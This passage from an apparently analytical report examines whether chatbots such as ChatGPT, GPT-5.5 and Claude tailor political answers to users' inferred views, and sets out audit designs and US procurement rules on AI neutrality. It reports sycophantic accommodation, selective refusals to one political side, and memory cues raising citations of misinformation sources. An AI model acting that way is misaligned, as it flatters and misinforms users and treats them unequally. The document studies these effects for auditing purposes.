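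These tests make it uncertain whether Timoneda's figures for GPT-5.5 apply to ChatGPT. None of them measured political slant, so they don't show whether ChatGPT's figures would be higher or lower.

The other large test with real accounts wasn't about politics either. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* by Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the same questions into their own accounts. When the question asked for five company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from the API but 35% of answers from users' accounts. We can't tell how much of this gap came from personalisation, because the users' accounts also differed from the API in all the other layers. The Princeton audit could isolate memory because it also collected answers from the same accounts with memory off, which this study didn't do.

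### Under one reply in ten thousand

In October 2025, OpenAI applied its bias scoring to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which no outside auditor has access to, and estimated that under 0.01% of all replies showed any signs of political bias.

The denominator is all replies, including recipes, computer code and holiday plans. OpenAI itself attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. It doesn't give the share of replies that are about politics, and the meaning of the estimate depends heavily on it:

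| Share of replies that are political (invented) | Highest share of political replies that could be biased |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Even a very low rate can involve many conversations. Wang, Baumann and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at billions of prompts a day, and 0.01% of a billion prompts is 100,000.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. OpenAI must have used some cutoff, since even its reference answers score above 0, but it doesn't state what the cutoff is. It also excluded behaviour tied to web search from its evaluation, a significant omission for questions about candidates and election news.

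The more basic problem for detecting conditional behaviour is that OpenAI scored each reply separately. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both ask how tariffs have affected the country, and one reply gives a little more space to higher prices while the other gives a little more to new factories. Each might pass as fair, and the difference would appear only when someone compared them. The OpenAI and Princeton results are therefore compatible, because almost every reply could meet OpenAI's standard while memory shifted the emphasis slightly toward each user's party.

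### Large effects in the laboratory, small ones in the field

The Princeton result is harder to reconcile with the experiments that state the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that one sentence describing the user as a conservative Republican moved most of the six models they tested from one side of the midpoint to the other. Some of the difference comes from how the studies measure change. In Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, a one-step change in an answer can flip the result for a question, while the Princeton figure is an average in standard deviations.

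The effects are easier to compare as shares of their scales. The table includes only OpenAI models. Its figure for the Princeton audit is based on the assumption that Democrats and Republicans each moved 0.10 standard deviations toward their own side, which makes the gap between them 0.20 standard deviations.

| Test | Information about the user | Difference measured | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
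| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on abortion | Several messages of opinion on abortion | Strong liberals vs strong conservatives | 36% |
| *Framing the Narrative*, GPT-6 Luna | Biography that states an ideology | Liberals vs conservatives | 17% |
| Törnberg and Schimmel, GPT-4o on the Political Compass | One sentence stating party and ideology | No information vs conservative | 16% |
| Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT | Whatever memory contains | Democrats vs Republicans | About 3% |
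| Timoneda, GPT-5.5 on guns | Several messages of opinion on abortion | Strong liberals vs strong conservatives | 1.5%, in the opposite direction |

The contrast remains when the results are put on a common scale, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Because the p-value is below 0.05, the Princeton shift is plausibly at most about 0.2 standard deviations, or only about 6% of the scale.

Weaker cues are probably the most important reason. In Timoneda's conversations, GPT-5.5 adapted strongly to an opinion on the topic in question, but when the topic changed to guns in the same conversations, it did not adapt in the usual partisan direction. Most of the Princeton questions were about candidates, policies and local events that participants may never have discussed with ChatGPT. When Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the API model a written profile of the user, its recommendations tended to vary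 even more than they did across real accounts, so invented profiles may be stronger cues than real histories.

Averaging over all participants also dilutes the effect. If memory revealed the politics of only one participant in five, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations for those people would produce the overall average of 0.10. The gap between Democrats and Republicans in that group would then be about 14% of the scale, close to the 17% for GPT-6 Luna. The Princeton researchers haven't reported how many participants had political information in memory, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

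The type of question probably matters too. Törnberg and Schimmel required a choice from a list, while ChatGPT in the Princeton study could write a long answer that covered both sides. The systems in Timoneda's experiment and in Fu and colleagues' also wrote freely, yet their answers still shifted a lot. But those researchers asked for the model's opinion, while the Princeton participants mostly asked for information. Even when they asked how to vote, ChatGPT nearly always avoided recommending anyone. An answer that describes two candidates can shift less than one that says whether abortion should be legal.

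The use of newer models is a less convincing explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel's models were older than those available in November 2026, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were fairly recent and still adapted noticeably to users. OpenAI may have reduced this adaptation in the version that participants used, but the audit did not test this.

Product safeguards, such as an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt to stay neutral on elections, could also be responsible. The comparisons of APIs and chat interfaces show that the layers around a model can change its behaviour a great deal. But they don't make safeguards the most likely explanation here, because two chat interfaces in the sycophancy test were much more likely to side with the user than the corresponding APIs.

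Finally, ChatGPT may still have had some personal information with memory off, such as the user's name and rough location. If it used these to guess someone's politics, the memory-off answers would already lean toward that person's views, and turning memory on would appear to change less. This probably explains little of the contrast, because a name and a state are weak evidence of which party someone supports.

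The Princeton team may be able to check the last explanation with data it already has, by comparing the memory-off answers of Democrats and Republicans who asked the same question in the same state. Separating the other explanations would take a new experiment. Participants could ask each question four times with memory off, twice unchanged and twice after a sentence stating their party, such as "I'm a Republican". If that sentence changed the answers much more than memory did, weak cues would explain much of the small field effect. If it had little effect, the cause would have to be the product, the model or the type of question. Researchers could then test the product's role by sending the same text to the closest API model, and the question type's role by asking for opinions as well as information.

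## When different answers to different users count as bias

The Princeton audit can show that ChatGPT gave Democrats and Republicans slightly different answers, but not whether it was wrong to do so. That depends on how a chatbot should treat people. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, but developers, researchers and governments mostly appeal to one of four standards: invariance, symmetry, legitimate adaptation and accuracy. An auditor can turn each into a testable condition.

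### Four standards

Invariance means that everyone who asks the same question gets an answer with the same substance. OpenAI asks for similar consistency across differently slanted versions of a question, where only the tone may vary. To extend this to users, an auditor would keep the question fixed, change only who is asking, and check that the refusal rate and the average stance stay the same apart from random variation. A chatbot that told everyone that abortion should always be illegal would pass, because invariance doesn't restrict which stance the answer takes.

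Symmetry lets answers vary as long as opposing users get equally good treatment. It is close to Anthropic's even-handedness, although Anthropic compares opposing requests instead of opposing users. Anthropic reasons that a model which argues better for one side, or won't engage with some arguments, fails to respect the user's independence. Applied to users, symmetry requires a chatbot to answer committed conservatives and committed liberals equally often, help them equally well and move equally far toward each. If s(0) is the answer to an undecided user, and −u and +u are equally strong conservatives and liberals, the last part is

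s(+u) − s(0) = s(0) − s(−u).

On the abortion scale, answers of 3, 5 and 7 pass and answers of 3, 5 and 5 fail. Answers of 5, 7 and 9 also pass, even though the liberal gets an answer close to their own view and the conservative gets a compromise. An auditor who compared end points instead of shifts would fail that system, and GPT-5.5's abortion answers nearly fit this pattern. Measuring equal treatment also takes judgment. In an evaluation similar to its paired test, Anthropic found that human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

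Adapting answers to users can be legitimate if part of an AI system's purpose is to serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. Only the second requires different answers for different people. To test it, an auditor could explicitly request each perspective and ask people who hold it whether the answer represents them well. The auditor should then remove the request and check that the model returns to its default, because otherwise the user isn't choosing the perspective.

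The hard question is whether a model may adapt its answers to what it guesses the user believes. If a voter describes his priorities and asks which candidate fits them, an answer that ignores those priorities is useless. If he later asks whether tariffs raise prices, his priorities have no bearing on the answer. Supporters of adaptation can argue that nobody wants to restate their values in every chat, and that a good teacher adjusts to a pupil without being asked. These arguments support adapting examples and explanations, but they are weaker for conclusions, because the guess may be wrong and users can't correct a guess they never see.

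Accuracy applies to settled questions and requires that every kind of user get an answer that matches the evidence. A chatbot that denies climate change to everyone is invariant but inaccurate. One that explains the science to people who accept it but refuses to discuss it with sceptics also fails. Deciding what is settled is difficult. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to judge whether a consensus exists. Many political questions also mix evidence and values. How immigration affects wages is a question about evidence, while how many immigrants to admit is largely about values, so an auditor may have to judge parts of the same reply by different standards.

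### Three chatbots under each standard

Suppose one chatbot tells conservatives that abortion should be illegal and liberals that it should be legal, with equal conviction. Another answers conservatives' questions but refuses to answer liberals'. A third gives everyone the same facts about immigration, but writes "illegal immigrants" to conservatives and "undocumented migrants" to liberals.

| Standard | Agrees equally with both sides | Refuses only one side | Same facts, different words |
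|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Fails | Fails | Passes if the words count as tone |
| Symmetry | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Legitimate adaptation | Passes only if users asked for their own side's view | Fails | Passes if users chose the words |
| Accuracy | Fails if it does the same on climate change | Fails if it does the same on climate change | Passes |

The standards diverge most on the agreeable chatbot. It meets the symmetry standard because it flatters everyone equally. But if it also tells users what they want to hear about climate change, it gives sceptics false information, and treating other users the same way doesn't correct that.

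Refusing requests from only one side is the easiest behaviour to condemn, because no standard permits it. An auditor still has to check that the two sides made comparable requests. Claude's selective answers on abortion, for instance, may have been a response to one user's demand for a ban without exceptions.

Whether matching a user's vocabulary counts as bias depends on the words. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" can both describe the same legal status, but "invasion" implies something about the migrants' intentions. OpenAI counts amplifying a user's political stance as bias. Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, so the third chatbot would break Anthropic's written rule even though it treats both sides alike.

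Invariance across users seems the best default for a contested question when the user hasn't asked for a perspective, because a user who gets a slanted answer didn't choose it and can't compare it with the answers others get. But invariance is the wrong test for a persuasive essay, where the user wants one side. The fair comparison there is with the essay that someone on the opposing side would get.

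### Inferred politics in the developers' own rules

OpenAI's answer lies in its chain of command, a set of rules about who can override what that its models are supposed to follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain as including the company's published rulebook, the Model Spec, along with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the April version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the weakest rules are "guidelines", which context or a user's history can override without any request. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. User-level defaults are stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override them.

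*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which ranks above a guideline. In the October version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI adds a commitment that personalisation in its own consumer products should never override anything above a guideline.

Together, these rules let ChatGPT write a conservative's case against a carbon tax when a user asks for one, but they don't let it slant an ordinary answer because its memory suggests the user is conservative. It can still adjust the length of its answer if it remembers that the user prefers short replies. OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026 but probably didn't change the treatment of personalisation much. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and the model's capabilities, along with some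 unspecified small edits.

Anthropic relies more on character, and one trait it has trained into Claude is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. If the trait applies to each conversation, and not just on average, it rules out adjusting answers to a user's apparent politics. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. A civil servant who guessed a visitor's party from a bumper sticker and adjusted the explanation of the tax rules to suit it would be doing the job badly.

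Both companies' rules therefore favour giving the same answer when the model has only inferred the user's politics, and adapting the answer when the user asks for a viewpoint. Neither company can guarantee that its models will do this, and Anthropic's standards apply only to its own platforms. A business that builds on Claude through the API can configure it to reflect the business's own values, so a slant found there may not violate Anthropic's standards.

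### Does memory count as a prompt?

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to implement President Trump's "Woke AI" order. It covers language models that federal agencies procure, with an exception for national security systems. Its truth-seeking principle resembles the accuracy standard. Its ideological neutrality principle requires nonpartisan tools and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

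OMB doesn't define that phrase, and an agency could easily need a definition. For example, an agency's assistant might store an employee's complaint about gun laws, then play down the figures on gun deaths when the employee asks for a summary of crime statistics months later.

The complaint is technically part of the prompt, because the system inserts it into the text that the model receives. But OMB writes elsewhere of "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", which suggests that by "prompt" it means a request a person makes. The employee asked only for a summary, so on this ordinary reading the employee's remembered politics did not prompt the judgment.

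A vendor has a better argument under "readily accessible," since the employee might be able to open a settings page and read the stored complaint. But the partisan judgment itself must be accessible, and a list of memories doesn't show that one of them changed a summary. A note saying "written from a gun-rights perspective" would reveal the judgment. A judgment based on inferred politics probably doesn't qualify under either half of the exception, but the wording is loose enough for a vendor to disagree.

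The word "intentionally" leaves a bigger gap. A developer who instructs a model to agree with conservatives has clearly encoded a partisan judgment, but one whose model learned from raters' rankings to agree with everyone may not have intended to. The requirement that models be neutral tools doesn't mention intent, but it bars manipulation "in favor of ideological dogmas", and a chatbot that favours a different dogma for each user doesn't clearly fit that description.

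In May 2026 the Department of Energy closed much of this gap for its own purchases, in a letter to contracting officers with the same title as the memo. Its contract clause forbids default responses that promote or disadvantage a party or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". Something the system infers from memory is not an explicit request. A vendor could still claim that a personalised reply isn't a "default" one, but that reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose. For now the department exempts its management and operating contracts.

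### What vendors have to prove

At minimum, OMB requires a vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that break the principles, and at least one card describing the model, system or data. An agency can also ask for system prompts, details of filters and the results of bias evaluations. OMB's example of such an evaluation is testing pairs of prompts on political topics.

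Prompt pairs usually don't specify who is asking, so a vendor could submit excellent results for a model that treats users differently. User complaints wouldn't reveal this either, because an employee who sees only their own answers can report a slanted one but can't tell that a colleague received a different one.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves. An OMB memo from April 2025 requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI, but M-26-04 doesn't mention independent evaluation for language models. Agencies also only have to amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and most of the leading developers already had contracts. The Department of Energy asks for somewhat more, including yearly re-verification and, where feasible, tests with prompt pairs and ambiguous questions, but it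 doesn't ask vendors to vary the user.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved away from the memo's language. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes a June draft that barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or other configuration. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC objected that the draft did not define its neutrality requirements, so an administration could use them to pressure developers to serve its own politics.

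The final clause drops that ban and most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Most people would consider a slant based on the model's memory of a user unsolicited, but an automated test that sends questions from a blank account would never produce one. The clause took effect on 19 October, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

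The Pentagon took the opposite approach the next day. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo dated 20 October reminded acquisition staff that they must comply with the White House's directives and gave them template contract language. M-26-04 remains in force until December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. A vendor selling the same chatbot to three agencies may therefore face three different definitions of neutrality.

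### Unequal treatment and harm

All of these rules concern how a system treats people, not how that treatment affects them. Bertrand and Mullainathan could show discrimination in callbacks without tracking which applicants stayed unemployed. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses only liberals treats them unfairly even if they quickly find what they need elsewhere. A chatbot can also harm people while treating them equally, for example by giving every voter the same wrong polling date.

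There is good evidence, including Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, that chatbots can change political opinions when instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. But persuasion experiments usually give the chatbot a position to argue for, regardless of the user. An accommodating chatbot takes the user's position, so these results don't show how it affects people.

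Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots could therefore widen the gap between conservatives and liberals even if the average opinion didn't change.

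There is experimental evidence that accommodation can polarise people, at least briefly, but the researchers had set up the chatbots to be agreeable and measured attitudes after short conversations. The Princeton team found a much subtler shift in ChatGPT's answers, and its audit did not measure whether users' beliefs changed. Results from a single deliberately flattering conversation can't show whether a small slant would have no detectable effect or would add up over years of daily use.

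Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts drove the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This supports OpenAI's distinction between tone and coverage. But participants rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users are likely to complain about the wrong systems.

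## How to design an audit that shows conditional behaviour

Users' complaints are a poor guide to unequal treatment, so an auditor has to directly compare how a model treats different users. Suppose a consumer group wants to find out whether a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals differently.

### Decide what to estimate

The group could ask how much more often the chatbot takes a position on abortion with conservatives than with liberals, and how far apart its positions are when it does. These questions are specific enough to test, while "Is the chatbot biased?" is too vague. Before collecting data, the group should write down both quantities and the smallest difference it would care about, such as 5 percentage points in the answer rate or half a point on the 0–10 scale. Otherwise the group can pick whichever comparison looks worst once the results are in.

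The standard of fairness affects which users the audit needs. Two opposing groups are enough to find a violation of invariance, but a test of symmetry also needs undecided users, because it compares each group's shift from the middle.

### Choose the cues and topics

A user's politics can reach the chatbot through a label ("I'm a conservative"), an opinion ("life starts at conception"), vocabulary ("unborn child" instead of "fetus") or stored memory. An audit should test these separately, because Fu and colleagues found that a model can follow a user's identity while moving away from their stated opinion.

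Memory is the hardest cue to control in a commercial product. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu couldn't always get ChatGPT to store the opinions they wanted. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) avoids this problem with TRACE, a program that runs a model inside a simple open-source assistant. The researcher controls the assistant's instructions, tools and memories, and TRACE logs everything the model receives.

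Hagar used TRACE to ask six models about the 2026 midterms in 3,000 trials, with the same search results whatever the memory contained. A memory that identified the user as a Republican shifted the models' citations to the right, as did a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. The second memory also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. The results apply to Hagar's assistant and may not carry over to ChatGPT, but they show that an auditor should record the sources a model cites as well as the positions it takes.

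An audit should test each cue on contested, settled and zero-stakes topics. Settled topics show whether the chatbot also adapts facts to the user. A zero-stakes topic helps auditors interpret answers on abortion that don't vary with the cue, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone about pizza can evidently respond to users' views. The audit needs at least two contested topics, because Claude answered strong conservatives more often on abortion but not on Catalan independence.

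### Include several baselines

No single prompt is certain to be neutral, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue, so the comparison group should use several. One user can ask only the test question, another can first chat about gardening for as many messages as the partisan users spend on politics, and a third can first discuss abortion without taking a side.

An audit that puts a political cue in a model's memory needs a baseline with a long but nonpolitical memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether stored preferences make models leave out information that users need for a decision. It found that a long memory alone raised Gemini's omission rate from 16% to 40%, and that the rate was 63% when the memory also contained a preference. An auditor who compared the 63% with the 16% for a short memory would attribute all 47 points to the preference, although the length of the memory caused about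 half of the increase.

The group should also test the audit itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The paper adapts earlier work by Kaplan that also used positive controls, which are cases where the researcher knows that an effect exists. In this audit, the null test would compare two batches of identical conservative conversations. For a positive control, the group could instruct a model to favour conservatives and check that the audit detects the bias.

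### Write many scripts

The group should write many scripts for each kind of user instead of running one script many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a test score into variation between questions and variation between replies to the same question. The same reasoning applies to scripts:

variance of the average = (variance between scripts ÷ number of scripts) + (variance between replies ÷ number of conversations).

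Suppose the variance is 1 between scripts and 4 between replies to the same script. With one script and 50 conversations, the variance of the average is 1.08, so the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1.04 points. With 25 scripts run twice each, which is also 50 conversations, the variance is 0.12 and the standard error is 0.35, about a third as large. An auditor who used one script and looked only at the spread of its 50 replies would report a standard error of 0.28, because those replies don't show how much results vary between scripts.

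Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how varied its replies are), because this can change the average answer and even increase the variation between questions.

Conservatives and liberals should write the scripts for their own side. A mixed panel can then rate how extreme, angry and realistic each script sounds, so that auditors can compare scripts with similar ratings. This would reduce the risk that one side's scripts are more provocative.

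### Check that the chatbot noticed the cue

A chatbot that treats everyone alike may be even-handed, or it may have failed to detect the user's politics. An audit can check this by asking the chatbot to rate the user's politics, as Timoneda did. On the three topics with five kinds of user, each one-step change in the user's assigned politics moved the rating by 0.5 to 2.5 points out of 10.

A chatbot that refuses to guess the user's politics may still have detected the cue. GPT-5.5 gave a rating in only 4 of 250 climate conversations, even though the scripts were explicit. Auditors should ask for the rating in a separate copy of each conversation, because the request could make the user's politics more prominent in later answers.

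### Test the product, then test it again

Results from an API may not apply to the chatbot people use, so the consumer group needs a fair way to compare the two. Wang and colleagues sent matching questions at almost the same time, used the same subscription tier for every account on a platform, and opened a fresh browser profile for each trial. Unlike them, the group would need to leave memory on for some of its tests.

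A practical compromise is to test many combinations through the API and repeat the most important ones in the product. The repeats should include some combinations where the API showed no difference, because the product might show one.

At each model release, the group should rerun the same scripts and score old and new replies with the same judge. It needs to save complete conversations, since developers withdraw old models. Some scripts should stay private in case a developer trains a model on the published ones.

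The group should also decide in advance what size of change is too small to matter, for example up to half a point in either direction. It can report stability only if the whole confidence interval for the change falls within that range. A small estimated change with an interval from −1.5 to +1.7 is inconclusive.

### Analyse engagement and stance separately

The group records whether the chatbot took a position and, if so, what it was. Let p(u, t) be the share of conversations with user group u on topic t in which it took a position, and s(u, t) the average position in those conversations. A simple model for each is

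p(u, t) = a(t) + b(u, t)

s(u, t) = c(t) + d(u, t).

Here a and c are the results for a baseline user on that topic, and b and d are the changes for group u. Because b and d can differ by topic, the model includes a user-by-topic interaction. Suppose conservatives get answers 20 percentage points more often than baseline users on abortion but equally often on climate change. A model without the interaction would average these into a 10-point advantage, which is wrong for both topics.

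An audit should estimate a separate value for each user group instead of fitting a line across the groups. Grok's answer rates on abortion, for example, rose and fell across the five groups, a pattern that a straight line missed. Comparing stance between topics takes more care than comparing engagement, because one point on an abortion scale doesn't mean the same as one point on a climate scale.

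### Why the answered questions can mislead

An auditor can compare positions only in conversations where the chatbot took one. Leaving out the other conversations can create a false gap between users with different politics, even if the auditor assigned those politics at random.

Suppose the group runs 100 conversations with conservatives and 100 with liberals, each set split evenly between questions about abortion early in pregnancy and late in pregnancy. Whenever the chatbot answers, its position scores 8 on the early questions and 4 on the late ones, whoever is asking. It answers 20 early questions from each group, plus 20 late questions from conservatives and none from liberals. So 40% of conservatives and 20% of liberals get answers. The conservatives' answers average 6 and the liberals' average 8, which looks like accommodation even though the chatbot never changed its position on either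 question.

Here, an auditor can compare the early questions separately, but won't always know which difference between conversations matters. Economists have a method for this. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied how Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages. Wages can be observed only for people with jobs, and the programme itself changed who had a job. Lee therefore put limits on the effect for people who would have been employed with or without the training, even though nobody can identify them individually.

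In the abortion example, assume that the chatbot would also have answered a conservative in every conversation where it answered a liberal. Then 20 of the 40 conservative answers come from conversations that would get an answer either way, and the other 20 are extra. The share to remove is

(0.40 − 0.20) ÷ 0.40 = 0.5.

The auditor doesn't know which half is extra and so tries both extremes. Removing the highest 20 conservative answers leaves an average of 4 and a gap of 8 − 4 = 4 points. Removing the lowest 20 leaves an average of 8 and no gap. Lee's bounds are therefore 0 to 4, which correctly include the possibility that the chatbot didn't accommodate anyone. If the conservative answers had been twenty 2s and twenty 4s, the bounds would be 4 to 6, and selective answering alone could not explain the gap.

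The bounds apply only to conversations in which the chatbot would answer either user. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) notes that this is the group for which such an effect is well defined. If the chatbot would refuse one of the users, there are not two positions to compare.

### The assumption behind the bounds

Besides random assignment, Lee's method requires monotonicity, meaning that changing the user from liberal to conservative can add answers but never remove them, or the reverse. An auditor can't verify this directly because each conversation has only one user. But if conservatives get more answers to one question and liberals get more to another, the assumption is implausible for the whole set. The auditor can then calculate bounds for each question separately. Using background information, such as which question was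 asked, can also narrow the bounds, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains.

Even small violations of monotonicity can make Lee's bounds exclude the true effect. In an example from *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), monotonicity holds approximately and the true effect is zero, but the bounds are 0.02 to 1.46. Lee's bounds also suit chatbots less well than employment, because chatbots' replies vary at random. A chatbot that usually favours conservatives might still answer a liberal and refuse a conservative by chance. Lee's bounds are therefore better used to check an audit's conclusion than as its main result.

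Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption by putting every missing answer at one end of the scale or the other. In the original example, the conservatives' average could be anywhere from 2.4 to 8.4 and the liberals' from 1.6 to 9.6, so the gap could range from −6.8 to +7.2. Lee's worst-case bounds for Job Corps were also wide, allowing any wage effect from −75% to +80%, while the trimming method narrowed the range to between −3.7% and 11.2% by the end of the four-year study.

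Timoneda calculated both kinds of bounds for the gap between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users on abortion:

| System | Answers removed from the group with more | Lee's bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
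| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |

The evidence that GPT-5.5 accommodated users doesn't depend on assuming monotonicity, but the evidence for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral does. Even with that assumption, Mistral's result is fragile because its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.02.

When an audit compares more than two user groups, the group with the lowest answer rate limits how many conversations the comparison can cover. Under the assumption in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024), the share of conversations that would get an answer whichever group the user was in equals that lowest rate. When GPT-5.5 was the sole judge, Grok took a position in only 7% of replies to undecided users, so a comparison across all five groups would cover about 7% of its replies.

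### Allow for mistakes and repeated answers

A judge model that sometimes confuses positions with refusals will distort the answer rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real positions that the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for real refusals. Suppose these are 90% and 95%. If the true answer rates are 40% and 20%, the judge's labels will give rates of about 39% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. Applying the formula to these measured rates recovers the true ones.

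The correction can fail if the judge makes different mistakes with different users. Suppose the model answers 30% of questions from both groups, and the judge recognises 90% of those answers. If it also recognises 95% of refusals to conservatives but only 85% of refusals to liberals, the measured answer rates will be 30.5% for conservatives and 37.5% for liberals, even though the true rates are equal. People should therefore label a sample of replies from every user group and topic, without seeing the user's politics. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the judge's error rates from such a sample, and criticises existing evaluations for often omitting confidence intervals.

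Replies from the same conversation also resemble each other, so three of them contain less information than one reply from each of three conversations. Clustered standard errors account for this, and Miller found that they can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. In Timoneda's experiment, clustering by conversation left the main conclusions unchanged but weakened the evidence that Grok's answers about guns followed users' views on abortion, raising the p-value from 0.001 to 0.022. If several conversations share a script, the auditor should cluster by script as well.

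An audit with many groups and topics will also produce some differences by chance. If there are no real effects, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies standard corrections across every comparison, including those a researcher might not report.

### How many conversations

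The consumer group wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a 5% significance level. For two answer rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

An audit needs about 1,090 conversations per group to reliably distinguish a 20% answer rate from a 25% one. With Timoneda's 50 conversations per group, and one answer counted from each, the higher rate would have to be about 45% for the audit to reliably detect the difference.

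For a difference of d standard deviations in stance, the formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

An audit needs about 1,570 answers per group to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 7,850 conversations per group if the chatbot answers only 20% of the time. To test whether the gap between users is 0.10 standard deviations larger on one topic than on another, it needs about 3,140 answers for each of the four combinations of user and topic. These figures assume that conversations are independent, so an audit whose conversations share scripts would need more.

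An audit needs fewer people when each user is their own control, as in the Princeton comparison of ChatGPT with memory on and off. If the answers people get under the two settings have a correlation of 0.5, about 785 people are enough to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, about 315 are enough. Asking each person several questions can reduce the number further. This design works for adding or removing a cue, but not for comparing real Democrats with real Republicans, because the same person can't take part as both.

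### Weight the results by real use

Suppose the audit score is the percentage of questions on which the chatbot's answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The score is 74 for the default user, 89 for progressives and 28 for conservatives, all near the middle of the ranges that Törnberg and Schimmel found. An even mix of progressives and conservatives averages 58.5, which is 30.5 points from either group's score and 15.5 below the default.

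To estimate the average score real users receive, the auditor weights each group's score by its share of political conversations. If 60% of conversations contain no political cue, 30% come from recognisable progressives and 10% from recognisable conservatives, the average is 73.9. This almost equals the default score, even though conservatives get 28. If the progressive and conservative shares are reversed, the average is 61.7.

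The weights should be based on conversations rather than users, because some people ask far more political questions than others. Surveys can roughly estimate who uses chatbots, but only the companies can measure how often users reveal their politics. An outside auditor should therefore show how the average changes under several plausible sets of weights.

Refusals also change how much each group counts in the average. If equal numbers of conservatives and liberals ask about abortion, and the chatbot answers 40% of the conservatives and 20% of the liberals, conservatives receive two-thirds of the answers. The auditor should report the average position in the answers separately from the share of people who get an answer.

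### Objections to auditing this way

Five user groups, four kinds of cue and six topics make 120 combinations, and running 1,090 conversations for each would take 130,800 in total. Auditors don't need equal precision for every combination. They can assign users, cues and topics at random in a smaller first round, so that each conversation contributes to several comparisons, then run large samples for a few comparisons chosen in advance. This design will miss some small effects, which an audit with no user comparisons would also miss.

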